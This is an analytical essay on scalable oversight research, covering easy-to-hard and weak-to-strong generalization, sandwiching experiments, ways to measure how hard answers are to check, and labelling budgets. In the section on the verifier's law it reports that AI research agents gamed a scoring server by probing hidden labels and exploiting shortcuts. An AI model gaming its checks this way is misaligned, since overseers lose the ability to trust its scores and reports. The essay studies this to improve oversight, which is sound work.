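Hase and colleagues also tested what happens when hard questions have less reliable labels. They gave wrong labels to a share p of the easy training examples and 2p of the hard ones. On the high-school and university science questions, training on easy examples produced a better model than training on hard ones once p reached about 10%. Error rates that high are plausible given the estimates Hase and colleagues cite, in which experts get about 90% right on a broad exam and at most 72% on difficult graduate-level questions.

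This is useful advice for anyone deciding which labels to buy, but mistakes in the hard labels can make the recovery figure misleading. In the earlier example, the accuracies were 50%, 58% and 60%. Suppose such mistakes lower the last figure to 57%. Recovery then rises from 80% to 8/7, or 114%, even though the model trained on easy examples still gets 58% right and generalizes no better than before.

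The 70% to 100% result doesn't have this problem, because it comes from the datasets' original labels, without the added mistakes. But even a genuine recovery of 100% doesn't mean a model is reliable. If easy and hard examples each raise accuracy on hard questions from 50% to 60%, recovery is 100%, but the model still gets 40% of those questions wrong.

### Training the grader on easy problems

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues came closer to studying verification, because they trained models to grade answers as well as produce them. They used MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems sorted into five difficulty levels. The models received solutions to problems at levels 1 to 3, but only the questions at levels 4 and 5. The researchers trained reward models on the easier problems to score a solution's steps, its final answer or both, and then used them to score solutions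 to the harder problems.

Sun and colleagues used these scores to choose among many solutions to the same problem. Suppose a model writes five solutions. Three give the answer 12, with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and two give 15, with scores of 0.7 and 0.8. Majority voting would choose 12. Weighted voting adds up the scores for each answer and chooses 15, by 1.5 to 0.6. Weighted voting beat majority voting in the experiments, and by a larger margin on the harder problems. The reward models had therefore learned something about good solutions that still applied at levels 4 and 5.

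The same approach worked for programming. A reward model trained only on introductory exercises chose the best of 16 programs for each harder exercise. On interview-level exercises, this raised the stricter of two scores from 6% with a single program to 10.7%.

Sun and colleagues also used reward models to train a solver with 7 billion parameters. It reached 34% on the full test, slightly above the 33% of an earlier model trained on all five levels. This result is less impressive when broken down by level.

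| | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training with the reward model | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| After | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |

These percentages imply that 262 of the 500 test problems were at levels 4 and 5. The solver's correct answers on these hard problems rose from 39 to 42, so nearly all of its improvement was on easy problems. With another set of training data, the increase on hard problems was seven. The voting results are therefore better evidence that a grader's judgment carries over to harder problems.

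This experiment uses a competition problem's level as a proxy for how hard it is to supervise, but the level measures how hard the problem is to solve. A person with the answer key can mark a final answer at level 5 as quickly as one at level 1. Sun and colleagues also judged the reward models mainly by the accuracy of the answers they helped choose, not by how often their verdicts were right. A reward model can improve a vote by scoring correct solutions slightly higher on average than wrong ones, even if it would approve most of the wrong ones when judging each separately. The results therefore don't give the reward models' true positive and true negative rates on hard problems.

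### What later studies overturn

Both of these studies divide problems into a few broad groups. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used a finer scale based on the recorded answers of more than 4,000 models to each of six standard tests. They borrowed a formula from educational testing:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Here θ is the model's ability and β is the question's difficulty, and the method estimates both from the pattern of right and wrong answers. When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. That chance rises to 88% when ability is 2 units above difficulty and falls to 12% when it is 2 units below.

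Kordi and colleagues sorted each test's questions by difficulty into ten equal groups. They trained seven models on one group at a time to reproduce the correct answers, then tested them on the other nine. Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty. The benefit shrank as the difficulty gap grew, and sometimes the model did worse than before training. For example, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the easiest tenth of a broad knowledge test improved on nearby groups, but its performance fell quickly in the harder half. Training on the hardest questions didn't reliably help with easy ones.

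These results undermine the idea that easy examples are enough however hard the target is. They don't refute everything in the earlier studies, partly because Kordi and colleagues report how much training improves a model, whereas Hase and colleagues compare the improvement from easy examples with the improvement from hard ones. If a model scored 50% before training and 51% after training on either easy or hard questions, Kordi and colleagues would report almost no benefit, and Hase and colleagues would report a recovery of 100%. On the school science questions that both groups used, Kordi and colleagues found almost no benefit from training at any level of difficulty. They also trained only solvers, so they didn't test the claim that graders generalize better.

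Training methods may explain some of the disagreement. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that models trained on simple planning problems improved on more complex ones with every method except plain imitation of correct answers, the method Kordi and colleagues used. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own successful attempts, worked best. But *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), which also used reinforcement learning, found that models trained on easier problems "fail to generalize upward". Models trained on the two hardest of five difficulty levels did best across all five.

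The planning study also found that a change in the form of the problems was a bigger obstacle than an increase in difficulty. When the test presented the same procedures in a different form from the training problems, training gave almost no benefit or did harm. This matters for oversight because unsolved research problems differ from textbook exercises in more than difficulty.

Studies also define difficulty differently. Kordi and colleagues found that their difficulty scores had little or no correlation with most human measures, such as school grade. On one test, questions with longer answers were slightly easier for models. Models can also struggle with tasks people find easy, such as counting. Kordi and colleagues see leaving out human opinion as an advantage of their scale. This makes sense for predicting which training data will help a model, but it is a drawback for studying oversight.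 For example, if a model fails to generalize to counting problems, its overseer can count the objects and supply the labels.

### Learning from a weaker model's labels

An overseer may be able to label the questions she cares about, but with many mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, imitated her with a small model. Their experiment, done at OpenAI, has three steps:

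1. Train a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels, then have it label new questions.
2. Train a large model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find the best the student could have done.

They measure success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Here the ceiling is the accuracy of the copy from step 3. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the copy 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the copy. Burns and colleagues varied the sizes of the two models and kept the tasks fixed, so the supervisor's mistakes stand in for the overseer's difficulty. These are real mistakes that researchers can count, so they measure labelling difficulty more directly than a school grade does, although they don't measure how long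 a label takes.

A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would recover none of the gap. The students nearly always did better than their supervisors, because a large model already has much of the ability a task requires and does not easily learn to imitate some of the supervisor's mistakes. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. Burns and colleagues got better results by also rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they differed from the supervisor's. For the largest student and the smallest supervisor, this raised the typical recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, recovery was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, but it could exceed 40% when the two models were close in size.

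The weakest results were on reward modelling, where a model predicts which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Students recovered about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%. This task is the closest to everyday oversight because its labels are judgments about candidate answers. Leike, a co-author, later said that reward modelling was the task he really cared about, and that the result was some evidence that training on human feedback won't scale. Additional training on the text of the replies raised recovery by 10 to 20 percentage points. However, the "correct" labels were people's actual choices, so if a student judged replies better than those people did, its improvements would be scored as errors.

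Small models are also imperfect stand-ins for people. Burns and colleagues expect future models to predict what people will say very well, including their mistakes, because the models learn from human writing. Their student models had not already learned to imitate small models in this way, which may have made the small models' mistakes easier to avoid. Some of the test questions probably also resembled text the students had already been trained on.

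Later theoretical work supports the worry about copying. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a student trained on a weak supervisor's labels doesn't converge on the right answers even with unlimited data. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) traces the limits mainly to the supervisor and the training objective. The supervisor has to be accurate, its confidence has to match its accuracy, and the student shouldn't train on its labels for too long.

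Hase and colleagues point out that the choice of baseline can also make weak supervision look more useful than it is. Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the large model scores 75% before any training and 76% after training on the supervisor's labels, and the ceiling is 80%. The trained model has recovered 16 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, or 80%. But the supervisor's labels improved the large model by only one of a possible five points, or 20%.

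In a recent study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 try to close the gap between two small models on a test of chat preferences. Two of the researchers had already spent a week adjusting earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in a combined 800 hours, which Anthropic says cost about $18,000. Their best method also worked on mathematics and programming tests, but another failed on programming.

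Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried one of the agents' best methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems. The improvement was half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they didn't draw out enough of the larger model's knowledge, and they don't consider the failure fundamental. But they also observe that the agents' methods tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they were developed on. The 97% result comes from two small models and one kind of data, so it doesn't show that weak supervision now works in general.

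### Non-experts with an unreliable assistant

Experiments with human overseers avoid the assumption that people make the same mistakes as small models. Bowman and colleagues used a design called sandwiching, which Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the experts then judge how well the non-experts did.

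Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in which answer keys replaced the experts. Participants, who acted as overseers, answered multiple-choice questions alone and while chatting with an AI assistant. Some questions came from specialised exams and were difficult because participants lacked the knowledge. Others were about stories of around 5,000 words and were difficult because participants lacked time. They had only five minutes per question, while the stories take 15 to 30 minutes to read.

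| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| Person with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people's combined answers, with the model | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

The assistant helped more with the stories, possibly because participants could check its claims against the text. They asked it for a quotation containing the answer and then looked for it in the story. For exam questions, they had nothing to compare its claims with. Some asked about each option separately, restarting the conversation each time, to see whether the assistant would contradict itself.

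The scores measure how often people and the model together chose the right answer, so this is again a test of labelling in which the label is the answer. It doesn't measure how well people judge an answer a model has already given. The results also show that people can be sure of wrong answers. When the combined vote on an exam question had the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

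The experiment was small, and Bowman and colleagues caution against relying on the method in high-stakes situations. They told participants the correct answer after each question, which a real overseer wouldn't learn. They also excluded the best participant from each of the two groups of five, because both did so well alone that they hardly counted as non-experts. The assistant is now several generations old, so the accuracy figures are mainly of historical interest.

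The result is still a counterexample to the idea that people can't supervise a task they can't do. Hase and colleagues say something close to this when they call hard training data "by definition difficult to label correctly". That is true under their definition of hardness, but not if "hard" means hard to solve, as the factoring example shows.

A supervisor may not need to judge whether an answer is correct. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a strong model answers a question, a weaker model criticises the answer, and the strong model revises it. The criticism improved the answers even when it gave only a general direction for revision, so a weak critic can help with problems that it can't solve. The researchers then trained the strong model to do as well without the critic, and it continued to improve over several rounds. Someone still has to check whether the critic's advice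 is good, because the method depends on the criticism not being misleading and its quality made a large difference.

### Every scored question has a checker

To score a model on a question, researchers need to know the right answer or have a way to recognise it, so they leave out questions that nobody can answer or check. All three accuracies in Hase and colleagues' recovery formula are scores on hard questions, so nobody could calculate any of them for such questions.

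This selection effect matters when the missing questions differ from the ones that remain. Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of the questions that experts can check and 60% of those they can't. Its published score will be 90%, and adding another thousand checkable questions won't bring the score closer to 60%. Hiding the answers during training doesn't solve the problem, because the questions are still ones that somebody could answer.

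Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested some ways in which the missing questions might differ. They studied methods for getting a model to distinguish true statements from false ones without labels for the task itself. Some of these methods use no labels at all, while others learn from an easy task, such as judging which of two numbers is larger. Canavan and colleagues changed standard datasets to make them more like real oversight:

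- They gave the model pairs of solutions to mathematics problems and added a character who agreed with one solution, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points.
- They asked whether politicians' and others' statements from a fact-checking website were true. Nearly all the methods sorted the statements more by political leaning than by truth.
- They mixed mathematics problems with political opinions that have no factual answer. The methods were about as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics.

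When nearly all the training examples of computer commands were safe, most methods became poor at recognising malicious ones. The imbalance didn't affect the easy-to-hard method, because it learned from an easy task and never trained on the imbalanced examples. With a 70-billion-parameter model, it gave a safe sequence of commands a better score than a malicious one 87% of the time, but only 67% of the time with an 8-billion-parameter model.

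Canavan and colleagues didn't test methods that retrain the whole model, including those of Burns and colleagues, and they admit that some of their datasets are unrealistic. But they found large failures by changing only a few features of the data, and they could detect these failures only because they had the correct answers. They warn that a method could fail without anyone realising in real cases where the answers aren't known, such as detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice.

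Researchers can sometimes find questions that have a reliable answer key even though overseers judge them badly. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes a gender-prediction task on which human labels were only 60% accurate, so the key must have come from something other than the labellers' judgment. A method that used no human labels did better on this task than one that relied on them. But when the researchers secretly defined a better poem as one that mentions the sun, the method did no better than guessing, because nothing in what the model had learned about good poems pointed to that rule. An overseer with an unusual goal would have to communicate it somehow, for example through labels.

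Sandwiching has the same kind of limit. Leike points out that it depends on hiring someone more expert than the participants, and that eventually there will be nobody more expert to hire.

### Does the verifier's law follow from the record?

The selection effect also weakens one argument for Wei's "verifier's law", which holds that AI systems are easier to train on tasks that are easier to verify. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train on:

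1. People agree on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Many solutions can be checked at once.
4. The result of the check closely tracks the solution's quality.
5. Solutions can be ranked from better to worse, not just marked right or wrong.

The second and fourth properties correspond to time and error, the two parts of checking difficulty. The fifth is about training, since a system learns faster if its feedback shows which of two failed attempts was better.

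As evidence, Wei observes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI systems have solved most of them so far. But he adds that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. Suppose AI systems could do 80 of 100 easily verified tasks and 80 of 100 hard-to-verify tasks. If researchers built benchmarks only for the easily verified tasks, all 80 solved benchmarks would be easy to verify, even though verifiability had made no difference. Benchmark results therefore can't establish the law without a comparison group of hard-to-verify tasks.

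Wei's other argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on which benchmarks exist. A system trained by trial and error learns from feedback on its attempts, so fast and accurate feedback lets it learn more. An automatic check that takes one second can run 43,200 times in the 12 hours that reviewers spend on one NeurIPS paper, and it can run on many computers at once.

The law is most convincing when somebody wants the answer to one particular problem. Wei's example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and improves on the best. It can search for the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of a given size. Anyone can check that the 11 hexagons fit, so it doesn't matter whether the system has learned anything that applies elsewhere. The check is enough to recognise an improvement, though it doesn't prove that no smaller hexagon would do.

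Many of the proofs in OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts had no Lean code and would take an expert far longer than a few seconds to check, yet the model produced them. This is evidence against the claim that AI systems can't learn tasks that are hard to verify. Wei's law is easy to misread as that claim, but Wei doesn't make it.

A system can also pass a check without doing what its developers wanted. The agents in the study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues had a nearly ideal check by Wei's standards. They could submit predictions to a server as often as they liked and get back a score for the share of the gap recovered. Some of them used the server to discover hidden labels by changing a single prediction and seeing whether the score went up. On the mathematics test, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct, so they could label solutions without learning anything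 from the weak supervisor. On the programming test, they ran the programs to see which ones worked. Some of the shortcuts succeeded on the separate test data meant to catch them. The researchers hadn't predicted any of this, and they recommend testing such methods on new datasets.

This result is arguably consistent with the law, because the score didn't closely track the quality of the methods and the check therefore lacked the fourth property. But the researchers learned of the mismatch only by reading what the agents had done and trying their methods elsewhere. A developer who wants to use the law to predict what training will achieve has to know beforehand how well the check tracks quality, and can find that out only by judging some of the work in another way.

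## Which difficulty should oversight research measure, and how?

Researchers have used school grades, pass rates and weak models' mistakes to measure how hard it is to supervise an answer. The best measure depends on what they want to find out. Suppose a hospital wants to train an AI system to summarise patients' records. Its managers could ask how the system's ability compares with a doctor's, how many of its mistakes a doctor would catch alone, how many she would catch with AI help, or how much sufficiently accurate labels would cost.

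### What each measure is good for

Solving difficulty suits questions about a model's ability. It is also easy to measure, because researchers with an answer key need only the model's pass rate. Giving people the same problems shows how far the model is ahead of or behind them.

Solving difficulty is a rough guide to checking difficulty. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), a study of language models as checkers, found a strong correlation across tasks between models' solve rates and their accuracy in judging answers. But the tasks fell into two groups, apparently because some, such as sudoku and 3-SAT puzzles, are easier to check than their solve rates suggest. The study treats matrix multiplication as a task with no quick check, although Freivalds' method provides one.

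The difficulty of checking an answer better predicts what training will do than the difficulty of solving the problem, because a wrong verdict misleads the model however hard the problem was to solve. Rejecting a correct answer wastes a good example, while accepting a wrong one rewards a mistake, so *Rate or Fate?* (2026), which studies training on unreliable rewards, gives each kind of error its own rate.

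An overseer's unaided error rate may overstate the difficulty of oversight if she will have AI help in practice. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewed court cases about debts that the defendant had not contested. With an AI assistant, they were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took 26% less time. But help doesn't always improve accuracy. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who used a new interface found an AI agent's errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

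The average effect of assistance can also hide a much smaller effect on questions the model gets wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at questions on which an AI model had low confidence. Showing people the model's answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right, but by only 5.3 points when it was wrong, a gain that could have been chance. Overseers most need help when the model is wrong, so studies of assistance should report the two cases separately.

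For someone with a fixed budget, the most useful measure of difficulty is how much a label of a given accuracy costs. Suppose a nurse charges $5 to label a summary and is right 80% of the time, while a specialist charges $60 and is right 95% of the time. The majority verdict of seven nurses costs $35 and is right about 97% of the time, if their mistakes are independent. But if a misleading summary fools all the nurses, asking seven is no better than asking one. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives the same warning about using AI systems to check AI systems.

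### A procedure for measuring checking difficulty

Checking difficulty takes more work to measure than a pass rate, because it depends on the overseer, the answers and the working conditions. *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* suggests making some of a model's responses deliberately better or worse, keeping the labellers and the model the same, and measuring people's speed and accuracy with different kinds of help. A fuller procedure could go as follows:

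1. Fix the overseer, the time limit and the tools. For example, the overseers might be programmers with three years' experience who have ten minutes per program and can run it.
2. Choose problems for which the researchers know the truth and the overseers don't. Record how often models solve each one, so that solving difficulty has its own figure.
3. Collect correct and wrong answers to each problem from one named solver. Show each overseer only one answer per problem, because a second answer could give away the mistake in the first.
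4. Tell every overseer the same thing about how often the solver is wrong.
5. Record each verdict and the time it took. When an overseer rejects an answer, ask where the mistake is.
6. Repeat with a stronger solver's answers to the same problems.
7. Repeat with AI assistance, assigning overseers to the assisted and unassisted groups at random.

The fourth step matters because expectations change how carefully people and models check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI reviewer checked drafts, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When the prompt gave the true rate, the reviewer looked something up in all 40 reviews. When the prompt put the rate at 3%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40, and the wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the drafts instead of none. The reviewer had the same ability in both conditions, and it corrected the mistake whenever it looked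 up a line that exposed it.

The location of the mistake matters because an overseer can reject a wrong answer for a bad reason. If she rejects a faulty program because she dislikes its variable names, her true negative rate will look good even though she would miss the same fault in a program with better names.

The results might look like this. The figures are invented.

| | True positive rate | True negative rate | Median time |
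|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker solver, no help | 90% | 70% | 6 minutes |
| Stronger solver, no help | 92% | 45% | 7 minutes |
| Stronger solver, AI critic | 80% | 65% | 5 minutes |

The critic helps the overseers catch more of the stronger solver's mistakes, but also leads them to reject more of its correct answers. Their overall accuracy rises from 68.5% to 72.5% if half of the answers are correct, but falls from about 87% to 78.5% if 90% are correct. A study that reported accuracy for only one of these shares of correct answers could make the critic look useful or harmful, depending on the share.

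The number of wrong answers also limits what a study can show. With 200 wrong answers in each condition, the margin of error on the critic's 20-point improvement is about 10 points. With 20 wrong answers in each, it is about 30 points, so the improvement could be due to chance.

### Where do the correct verdicts come from?

Measuring an overseer's errors is the main obstacle because it requires ground truth. If researchers had an easy way to find out whether an answer was right, the overseer could usually use it too, and the answer would no longer be hard to check. Researchers therefore need problems whose answers they can verify in a way the overseer can't. Bowkis and colleagues recommend tasks that only experts can judge, and research projects that finished too recently for a model to have learned the results in training.

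Expert labels are the most direct source. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) collected correct and flawed solutions in several fields and had experts check them. For the medical part, they chose 319 exam questions, 80% of which GPT-4 had answered wrongly according to the answer key. Two clinicians considered each question without seeing the key and spent a median of 29 minutes on it. Individual clinicians still agreed with the key only 51% to 59% of the time, and on 97 questions neither clinician chose the key's answer.

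Recchia and colleagues couldn't tell whether the clinicians or the answer key had been wrong on those 97 questions, or whether British and American medical practice differed, so they left the questions out of their main results. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it removes 30% of the questions, probably including some of the hardest to judge. One clinician also seemed open to suggestion, agreeing with the model 69% of the time before the researchers mentioned that it did badly on these questions and 58% afterward. The other clinicians' agreement did not change significantly.

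Researchers can test predictions against outcomes instead of relying on experts. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six AI models seven new research papers and had them propose small follow-up experiments. For each experiment, the model set a threshold for the result and estimated the chance of passing it. AI systems then attempted all 415 experiments, including those the models had ranked last. Running only the top-ranked experiments would not have shown whether the others would have worked. The models' forecasts were better than a simple base rate, but not measurably better than those of a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the proposals.

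An outcome settles only the exact question asked beforehand. Four sets of proposals in Kanke's study tested whether a model's own errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. Three required a difference of 5 percentage points and passed. The fourth required 8 points and failed, although the reviewers thought all four results supported the idea. Whether an experiment was sound and worth running also remained a matter of judgment, which Kanke left to three AI models, including two of the six that had proposed the experiments.

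Outcomes can also take a lot of work to measure. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), expert researchers spent an average of 103.4 hours carrying out each of 35 unpublished ideas, which produced 33 usable comparisons between an idea and an existing method. An AI system predicted 21 of them correctly, or 63.6%, which is too few to rule out guessing. Some outcomes are too dangerous to wait for. Leike gives the example of whether an AI agent's actions would harm someone.

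A faster method is for a researcher to plant a flaw in an answer and see whether the overseer finds it. Leike points out that the researcher doesn't need to know how good the original was, because the altered version is almost certainly worse. However, it is hard to make planted flaws resemble natural ones.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. AI reviewers found the errors in his first attempt too easily, so he made them subtler, partly by deleting information. The best system then caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all deletions. For instance, he had removed one paper's statement that the researchers had reported every measure they used.

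The detection rate depends on how subtle the researcher makes the flaws. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors at several levels of severity in astrophysics and machine learning papers, and almost every system caught more of the blatant ones. A detection rate of 71% is therefore weak evidence of how well a system catches natural errors, unless the planted errors are about as subtle.

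Planted flaws also don't measure how often an overseer objects to something correct. The system that caught 71 errors in Litvak's test made 512 comments, or about 51 per paper. The original papers had problems of their own, so he couldn't tell how many of the other comments were justified. *To Err Is Human* (2025) dealt with this by testing an AI checker in two ways. The researchers measured how many of 90 planted mistakes the checker found, and separately reviewed 316 mistakes it had reported in 60 published papers to see how many were real.

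A batch with many planted flaws can also make overseers unusually alert. *Counting the Bandages* mentions that people doing visual searches are known to miss more targets when targets are rare. Someone who finds a bug in every second program during a test may do worse at work, where only one program in a hundred might have one.

Each source of truth has a different weakness, so researchers can use one to test another. For example, they could collect programs with natural bugs that thorough tests had exposed, plant bugs in some correct programs, and compare how often overseers catch each kind. If overseers caught both equally often, planted bugs would be a reasonable substitute where no such tests exist. If they caught far more of the planted bugs, the researchers would need to plant subtler ones. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), a study in which people planted the bugs, suggests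 training models to plant them instead, because the results might look more like the bugs models make naturally.

### How much accuracy does a labelling budget buy?

Perfect labels may not be worth their price. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied how to divide a budget between a few accurate labels and many unreliable ones. They priced an accurate label at $1 and an unreliable one at $0.10. These amounts are hypothetical, since accurate labels for the problems they have in mind would cost far more.

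The unreliable labels came from a model with half a billion parameters, and the accurate labels were the datasets' own answers. A model with 8 billion parameters was trained first on the unreliable labels and then on the accurate ones. Every task consisted of yes-or-no questions about language, science or everyday situations. The table gives the best accuracy for each budget, averaged over three tasks.

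| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

With a small budget, it was best to buy only cheap, unreliable labels, because the model couldn't learn the task from a handful of accurate ones. With a large budget, it was best to buy only accurate labels, and in between, a mixture did better than either alone. At $257, a mixture of 90% cheap labels has about 1,200 cheap labels and 135 accurate ones, with roughly half the money spent on each kind. Cheap labels first move the model in the right direction, but once it has learned most of what it can from them, extra money is better spent on accurate ones.

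Using the labels differently, by adding two solved examples to each question, also raised accuracy at the $65 budget from 70% to 75%. Larger models needed fewer labels, and GPT-4o-mini reached 92% on a broad knowledge test after training on about ten labels.

Mallen and Belrose assumed the prices, and their cheap labels came from a small model, so the dollar thresholds don't apply to human overseers. They also say it is unclear how closely their tasks resemble work that challenges experts. But their approach shows why a developer deciding which overseer to hire needs to know each candidate's error rate, the price of her labels, and how many labels the model needs.

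Later studies consider other ways to divide a budget. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) limits the error in the finished labels and replaces as many expert labels with AI labels as that limit allows. In one test, GPT-4o alone saved about 14% of the cost of expert labels and Claude alone saved 8%, but choosing between them for each article saved 42%. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) divides a fixed budget between labels and people's preferences among AI-generated outputs. *When Is Coarse Supervision Worth It?* (2026) compares detailed ratings on several criteria with cheaper overall scores. Under its assumptions, adding overall scores has limited benefit even when they cost almost nothing.

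These calculations can go wrong if a label's accuracy changes after the developer has set the price. For example, a labeller with an AI assistant may start copying its answers, including its mistakes, while the developer still pays for human judgment. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proposes occasional "sentinel" tasks, in which the assistant's label is deliberately wrong, to show whether the labeller is still checking. These are a kind of planted flaw, placed in the assistance instead of the answer.

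### How benchmark builders keep the two apart

People who write tests for AI systems already treat difficulty of solving and ease of verification as separate requirements. In *Good Benchmarks*, Bercovich (2026) draws on experience with Terminal-Bench and asks that every task be both difficult and verifiable. A task is verifiable if a program can check the result, accepting nearly all correct solutions and rejecting nearly all incorrect ones.

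Agents may also fail a task because its instructions leave out something they need, so Bercovich suggests adding the disputed information. If the task then goes from very hard to very easy, it was only testing whether the agent knew one fact. A similar experiment tests the checking program. If the agent still fails after being told which method to use, the program may be rejecting correct work.

*AutoSciBench* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) automated the process for scientific data analysis. One AI agent writes a task with its data and answer, and another attempts it several times. An AI judge then rates the task's verifiability, meaning whether it has a definite answer that can be marked, and its difficulty, based on how often the attempts succeed. If the task falls short on either, the first agent revises it, for up to ten rounds in total.

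A solver could complete one early task by counting the distinct genetic barcodes in a file. The revised version added copying errors like those real sequencing machines make, so the solver had to work out which barcodes were really the same. This made the answer harder to find but no harder to mark, and all three attempts failed.

The ratings show that the two properties can vary independently. The table compares human-written tasks with tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol generated. Accuracy is the average across ten models.

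| Tasks | Verifiability, from 1 to 5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Computational biology, by people | 2.43 | 79.8% |
| Computational biology, generated | 4.08 | 74.1% |
| Materials science, by people | 4.76 | 95.7% |
| Materials science, generated | 3.93 | 77.6% |

The generated tasks were harder than the human-written ones in both biology and materials, but they were more verifiable only in biology and were less verifiable in materials. Two AI models rated verifiability, and one of them also wrote the generated tasks, so these ratings are weaker evidence than an overseer's measured error rates would be.

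Both sets of rules favour tasks that are hard to solve and easy to mark. Bercovich rejects requests such as "make this game more fun". Tasks chosen this way are suitable for measuring ability, but they leave out much of the work that people find hard to oversee. Oversight researchers can still use these tasks if they hide the checking program from the overseer.

### An experiment with four kinds of training data

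Problems that are harder to solve tend to be harder to check, so a study that compares easy problems with hard ones usually changes both kinds of difficulty. To find out which kind affects how well training generalizes, researchers would need training data from all four combinations of easy or hard to solve and easy or hard to check. The following study is hypothetical, and its figures are invented.

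The researchers choose 500 easy programming exercises, which models solve 90% of the time, and 500 hard ones, which models solve 20% of the time. For each exercise, they collect one correct and one wrong program, as determined by a thorough set of hidden tests. One group of programmers has ten minutes to judge each program and can run it on some ready-made tests. Another group judges the same programs but has only two minutes for each and can only read them. The first group gets 5% of its verdicts wrong, and the second gets 25% wrong.

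The researchers would have to adjust the conditions until these error rates were the same for easy and hard exercises. Otherwise, the hard exercises would also have worse labels, and the comparison would mix the two difficulties again. They would also have to match the split between wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected programs.

They then train four copies of one model to judge programs, each on 1,000 verdicts from one combination, and test all four copies on new programs for hard exercises. The columns show four possible sets of results, measured in balanced accuracy.

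| Training data | Only solving difficulty matters | Only checking difficulty matters | Both matter | Each depends on the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to solve, easy to check | 70% | 80% | 75% | 75% |
| Easy to solve, hard to check | 70% | 70% | 65% | 75% |
| Hard to solve, easy to check | 80% | 80% | 85% | 85% |
| Hard to solve, hard to check | 80% | 70% | 75% | 65% |

If only the difficulty of solving a problem matters, developers should train on hard problems and worry less about mistaken verdicts. But accurate verdicts on easy problems are as good as those on hard ones if only the difficulty of checking the answer matters.

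When both matter, hard exercises add 10 points and poor checking subtracts 10. A study that compared only the first and last rows would find 75% in both and might conclude that difficulty has no effect. In the final column, hard exercises help if the verdicts are accurate and do harm if they aren't. Hard and easy exercises have the same average there, so researchers have to look at all four results separately.

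Giving each copy 1,000 verdicts also ignores how long each verdict takes. In 100 hours, the programmers could make 600 careful checks or 3,000 quick ones. The researchers should therefore repeat the comparison with equal budgets, as Mallen and Belrose did, because many quick verdicts might teach the model more than a few careful ones.

This design captures the effect of checking difficulty only through the label errors it causes. A model might also learn something different from hard-to-check material even when every label is correct. To test that, researchers could write a clear and a tangled version of each program and train on the correct verdicts for both.

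No published experiment appears to have filled all four cells using an overseer's measured errors. He, Yin and Peng (2024) came closest in *Guiding Through Complexity*. They split hard mathematics problems into two or three easier subproblems each. They then replaced 0% to 100% of the correct solutions with wrong ones, in steps of 10%, and trained a model with 8 billion parameters on the result. Training on hard problems with 90% wrong solutions produced a model that scored about 11 points higher on the MATH test than training on subproblems with 10% wrong solutions.

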